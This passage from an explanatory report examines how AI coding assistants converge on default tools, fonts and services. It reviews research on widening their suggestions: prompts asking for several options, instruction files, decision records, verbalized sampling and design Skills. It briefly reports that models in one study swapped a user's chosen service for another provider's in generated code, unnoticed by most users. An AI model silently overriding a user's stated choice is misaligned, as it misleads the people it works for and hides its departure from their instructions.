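The easiest measure is to write a few lines about how to solve the problem before opening the assistant. Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* gives similar advice: "Do the thinking before you prompt." There is little evidence that this helps. The Copilot experiment gives only a hint of a benefit, and Anderson and colleagues found none from listing ideas before using ChatGPT. Even so, the notes let the engineer see what the assistant's default would replace. Saghi and colleagues also report that participants did not spend the time they saved on creative thinking, so a team that wants exploration probably has to set time aside for it.

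Researchers have tested requests for several options, though only on models from 2024 and earlier. *The Invisible Hand* compared ways of wording a request across seven models. For 20 requests without code, the researchers measured how unequally the answers drew on different providers, using the Gini coefficient. For 200 requests with code, they counted how often the model swapped the user's service for another provider's. These are averages across the models:

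| Added instruction | Gini coefficient | Answers that swapped the service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 30% |
| Think step by step | 0.87 | 27% |
| Be fair and objective | 0.87 | 44% |
| Write several versions with different services | 0.76 | not tested |
| Do not change the service | not tested | 20% |
| Use this named service | not tested | 10% |

Only asking for several versions clearly widened the choice of provider. Part of that gain is automatic, because five programs that use different services have to draw on several providers. In a category with twenty providers, a model that always offered the same five equally often would still score 0.75, so the result could come from a fixed shortlist. A shortlist helps only if the engineer compares its entries, and the researchers did not test which version people would pick. Generating five programs also costs more than generating one, so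 a team could ask for five short descriptions and have the assistant write code for only one.

Asking for reasons makes that comparison easier but may not preserve variety. When Twist and colleagues had two models rank programming languages before writing a web server, the choices became more suitable and differed less between the two models.

Teams can also state their constraints, which gives the model information that its default choice doesn't reflect. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends stating constraints precisely and explaining the reason behind an instruction. For example, "This service has to run for weeks without an internet connection" is better than "don't use the usual database", because it also rules out other unsuitable products. If teams with different needs state them, their choices can differ where those needs matter.

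The swap rates come closest to testing this. Naming the service cut swaps by two-thirds. The starting rate was 30%, compared with 2% across the full study, because roughly half of the requests with code had already triggered a swap. Those requests might have produced fewer swaps on a second try anyway, but the rate rose when the researchers asked for fairness, so a second try alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The instruction is short and worth adding, since 87% of participants in the study's test with people did not notice a swapped service.

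### Instruction files and decision records

A team can put its constraints in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md instead of repeating them in every request. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files with four pairings of agent and model. The agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Developer-written files raised the average success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files that the agents generated lowered it slightly, also not significantly, and raised costs by 20% to 23%.

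The agents followed the instructions, which matters more for variety. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv probably also use it, which exaggerates the contrast. But agents also used project-specific tools more with a file than without one. A line in the file is therefore a dependable way to override a default, though the study measured only whether the code passed its tests, not whether a tool suited the project.

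Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent could not learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions. Folder overviews did not help agents find the relevant files sooner. Ong reports a more favourable estimate from one engineer at Cars24, who said a well-written file cut suggestions with the wrong architecture by about 70%, but there is no published comparison behind that figure.

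Because agents follow instruction files, these files can also lock in a team's own habits. A rule to use a certain library stays in force after the reason for it has gone, and new team members may never see an alternative. Ong points out that one file in a popular template steers every project that starts from it. Instruction files can therefore make practice more uniform across teams when they are copied, even if they help the original team stay distinctive.

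*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists two studies among null or conflicting results, one by Gloaguen and colleagues and a later one, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026). It advises teams to measure their context files and maintain them like configuration. Its author found a README for a collection of agent instructions that gave three inconsistent counts of its own contents. Teams would do well to write the reason and a review date beside each rule about a costly choice, and to delete rules that no longer change what the agent does. An easy way to check a rule is to delete it and repeat the task. In *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*, a developer describes removing a set of downloaded instructions from Claude Code and getting identical output.

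Decision records help teams remember the reasons for their choices. A record is a short note, stored with the code, that states what the team chose, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. The argument for records rests on reasoning, not experiments. Writing one forces somebody to notice that a choice exists, which is easy to miss when an agent sets up ten things at once. A later reader can also see when to reconsider. For example, if the team chose something because it had only one customer, that reason no longer holds once it has a second. If the assistant writes the record, however, it may only give a plausible reason for whatever it picked, so an engineer should at least supply the requirement that determined the choice.

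### Asking a second model

Asking a second model is more useful for some decisions than others. In *The Invisible Hand*, 80% of GPT-4o's programs for sending email used SMTP, a standard protocol, compared with only 20% of Llama 3.1's. An engineer who asked both would often have seen two approaches. For speech recognition, nearly 79% of the seven models' programs used Google's service. If two models each chose it at that rate, both would propose it about 62% of the time, and the engineer might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

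No experiment has tested whether consulting a second model makes teams' finished work more varied. When overlap between rival agents was measured, they often chose different products but agreed almost completely on small conventions, so a second model is probably more useful for choosing products and would add little on conventions. The engineer should give the second model the requirements without the first model's answer, which may anchor its reply. If both models agree, it takes little effort to ask what facts about the project would make their choice a mistake.

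### Getting wider suggestions out of a model

Tool makers can change more than the wording of a request. The obvious method is to raise the temperature, but Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that output stayed narrow even at high temperatures. They attribute part of the narrowness to the chat templates that mark who is speaking. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why sampling rules often fail to restore useful variety, and warns that a diversity score means little when many of the outputs are poor. This matters in programming because broken code can raise a diversity score without adding a useful alternative.

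Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose changing the question instead. They trace much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. If α is the strength of that preference and β the penalty that keeps a model near its earlier behaviour, the ideal result of training becomes

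new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β),  γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, only the power γ matters. If α equals β, γ is 2, so the raters' preference for familiar answers narrows the output as much as a temperature of 0.5 would.

Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The most typical reply to that request is a varied set of jokes rather than the single most typical joke. In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from a direct request, and it recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before post-training. Diversity increased more in more capable models. Users could also adjust how varied the answers were by asking only for those with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10.

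The tasks did not include software design, where the method calls for caution. When Claude 4 Sonnet named American states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often each state occurs in a large collection of training text. Probabilities for databases would likewise reflect popularity, but an engineer needs to know which database suits the project. A tool that borrows this method should therefore list the trade-offs of each option, perhaps instead of the probabilities.

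Asking for a plain list may work about as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all possible answers to simple questions. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, the plain request covered 76.3% and the version with probabilities 77.6%. The placement of the instructions made more difference than whether they mentioned probabilities.

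*SimpleStrat* opens with the example of a model that chose rock 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock paper scissors. The paper's method uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and draws from each. It improved coverage by up to five times on questions with many valid answers. A coding tool could similarly draw one candidate each from relational databases, document stores and simple files. This is a reasonable way to build a shortlist, but the final choice should not be random because it needs to suit the customer.

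Developers can also retrain the model. *PRISM* (2026) presents a training method that lets users request variety, and reports that the method kept solutions varied during further training on mathematics and code. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models are sometimes more varied than the target, and that further training can move them closer to it whether they start out too varied or not varied enough. Someone has to choose that target, and there is no obvious one for software. Matching what programmers used five years ago would restore variety but also bring back outdated tools.

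### Anthropic's guidance on web design

Anthropic has tried to suppress its own model's defaults in web design. According to its *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), a model asked for a landing page without further guidance almost always produces the Inter font, a purple gradient on white and little animation. To counter this, the company wrote a prompt of about 400 tokens on fonts, colour, motion and backgrounds. Developers can store the prompt as a Skill, a file of instructions that the model loads only when a task calls for it, so it doesn't take up space in unrelated requests.

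Anthropic shows three pairs of pages made with and without the Skill, and those made with it look more distinctive. A company that wants to stand out from its competitors would also need to see how much pages differ when different customers use the same Skill, but Anthropic did not publish that comparison. Those pages may share features because, as Anthropic warns in the prompt, the model still tends to converge on common choices, such as the font Space Grotesk. In an earlier example in the same article, Anthropic recommends Space Grotesk as a good alternative to Inter. Telling a model to avoid its default can lead it to another common choice, and the examples it is given can determine which one.

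Later material is consistent with this. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 as having its own consistent house style, with a warm cream background in place of the purple gradient. The version of the *frontend-design* Skill on skills.sh relies more on the customer's subject. It instructs the model to identify the product, its audience and the page's main purpose, and to draw visual choices from that industry's materials and vocabulary. This seems more promising because customers with different businesses supply different inputs, though two accounting firms may still get the same page.

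OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions* has similar copy-and-paste text for avoiding common defaults in the interfaces GPT-5.5 generates. Tools can also show users several designs. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes an instruction telling Anthropic's design tool to offer at least three variations, starting with basic ones and becoming more creative. It is unclear whether users will choose the more creative ones, since extra ideas restored little variety in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

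### Where defaults enter when people prompt for a website

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, looked for the moments at which a tool could intervene. Vibe coding means building software by describing the desired result, often without reading the code. They reviewed 63 papers, articles and online discussions and tried six tools, including ChatGPT Canvas, Lovable and Replit. From these they derived a common sequence:

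1. The person chooses a tool.
2. The person describes the site, often vaguely.
3. The model generates it, filling the gaps with its own choices of layout, colours, content and technology.
4. The tool displays the result.
5. The person asks for changes, and the model revises the site until the person is satisfied.
6. The person may publish it.

Shin and colleagues recommend intervening when a person first describes what they want and again when they ask for changes, because people can still steer the result at those points, even though the defaults enter during generation. People accept the first version because it looks finished, because they may not understand the code well enough to change it, and because failed revisions discourage them from asking for anything unusual. Of the six tools, only Replit asked for more detail when the request was too short.

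They call their remedy productive friction, by which they mean deliberate pauses that make a person decide something. A café owner in São Paulo would choose between several local styles before the tool generated a page in the international coffee-shop look. A company's tool would compare each draft with the company's existing designs and have the user say whether any differences were intentional. Across the web, a menu beside the "Generate" button would offer styles maintained by communities, and each page would be labeled with its style so that developers of later models could tell deliberate designs from generic output.

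Nobody has tested these proposals, and the study does not measure whether vibe-coded sites are alike. The menus could also create new defaults. If every café owner saw the same four styles, the effective number of styles could not exceed four, which is better than one but far fewer than a city's cafés might otherwise produce. A tool also cannot rely on the model to judge which style is local. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, models gave a site for a Japanese audience a minimalist layout, and the stated reason was cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense pages.

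The idea may carry over well to coding agents if they ask sparingly. An agent that paused over every variable name would be useless, but pausing before a step such as creating a database, to name two alternatives and a drawback of each, would interrupt a new project only a few times. The agent has to pause before it installs anything, because afterwards the programmer is comparing a working system with a hypothetical one.

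### Documentation, public measurement and paid placement

An assistant can't present an alternative fairly if it has information only on an old version. Current documentation helps newer tools compete before the next round of training. Ong lists several companies, including Stripe, Supabase and Vercel, that publish material for models, such as llms.txt files and structured examples. Some also run servers that connect agents directly to their products. But this may favour the vendors with the most staff to write the material, and in tests of older models on new languages, documentation alone was a weak substitute for training data. Tool makers could reduce an agent's bias towards its default choice by having it look up several candidates before it picks one.

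Published tests would let engineers see a model's default choices before they adopt them. Amplifying's tests are a start. A group that sells nothing to tool makers could send a fixed set of requests to each new model in several projects of each type, repeat every request, and publish the effective number of options with a margin of error.

Comparing the results with market shares can reveal large gaps. *The Invisible Hand* cites a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the cloud hosting programs written by the seven models, Amazon's share was above 30% and Microsoft's was 2%. The researchers suggest matching models' preferences to the market, but that would be a mistake as a general rule, because a good new product has no market share yet. Market figures are useful for spotting surprising defaults, which somebody can then explain or correct.

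The last proposal for the industry is to disclose paid placement. *The Invisible Hand* warns that a model developer could favour sponsors' services in generated code. Ong lists joint marketing, evaluation partnerships and inclusion in official prompting guides as ways for a vendor to get into a model's defaults. Neither source documents a payment for a recommendation, but the incentive is clear. Anthropic and OpenAI each own a developer tool that their own agent picked more often than the rival agent did.

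A useful disclosure would cover ownership and partnerships as well as payments. It would also have to appear where the choice is made. An agent may install a product without showing the programmer a recommendation, so few of the people affected would see a notice on the company's website. The agent's summary of its changes is a better place. Disclosure would give engineers a reason to ask for alternatives when the assistant's supplier gains from its suggestion. It would not by itself widen the range of suggestions, and it cannot reveal a preference that comes from training data.

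### Monitoring one company's choices

A company doesn't have to wait for the industry to measure its own choices. Take a hypothetical company that starts 40 services a year. For each one, engineers record the datastore, the reason for choosing it, and whether a person, an assistant or a template proposed it. The counts might be:

| Datastore | Previous three years | This year |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 60 | 30 |
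| MySQL | 24 | 4 |
| MongoDB | 18 | 3 |
| DynamoDB | 12 | 2 |
| Cassandra | 6 | 1 |
| Effective number | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The fall looks large, but the small sample may explain part of it. To check this, an analyst puts all 160 services in one pool, draws 40 at random, calculates their effective number, and repeats this a few thousand times. About 95% of the results will be between roughly 2.6 and 4.1. This year's figure is below that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

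If PostgreSQL had risen to only 24 of the 40 services, with the others keeping their relative shares, the effective number would have been about 3.3, well within the range expected by chance under the same check. A company of this size will notice a large shift within a year but needs several years of records to detect a gradual one.

A real fall in variety still has several possible causes. The company may have built more ordinary web services than usual, in which case the analyst should compare only services of the same type. The record of who proposed each choice helps separate an assistant's influence from that of a new template or a new head of engineering.

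Suppose 26 of this year's records give a reason connected to the service's needs and 14 give none. Of those 14, 13 are for PostgreSQL, so their effective number of datastores is 1.3, compared with 3.0 for the other 26. This only weakly suggests that unexamined choices are more uniform, because a split at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time even if reasons had nothing to do with the datastore.

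The company therefore reviews those 14 decisions and leaves most of the others alone. At half an hour each, the reviews take seven hours a year. Each should happen in the service's first weeks, while moving is still easy. The reviewer asks what data the service will hold, what would make PostgreSQL a poor fit, and how much work a later move would take. Most of these services will probably stay on PostgreSQL, with the missing reason added. The reviewer also checks a few of the 26 decisions that have a reason, to see whether the reason is a need that another datastore would not have met. "Reliable and widely used" is too general, because it would justify PostgreSQL for all 40 services.
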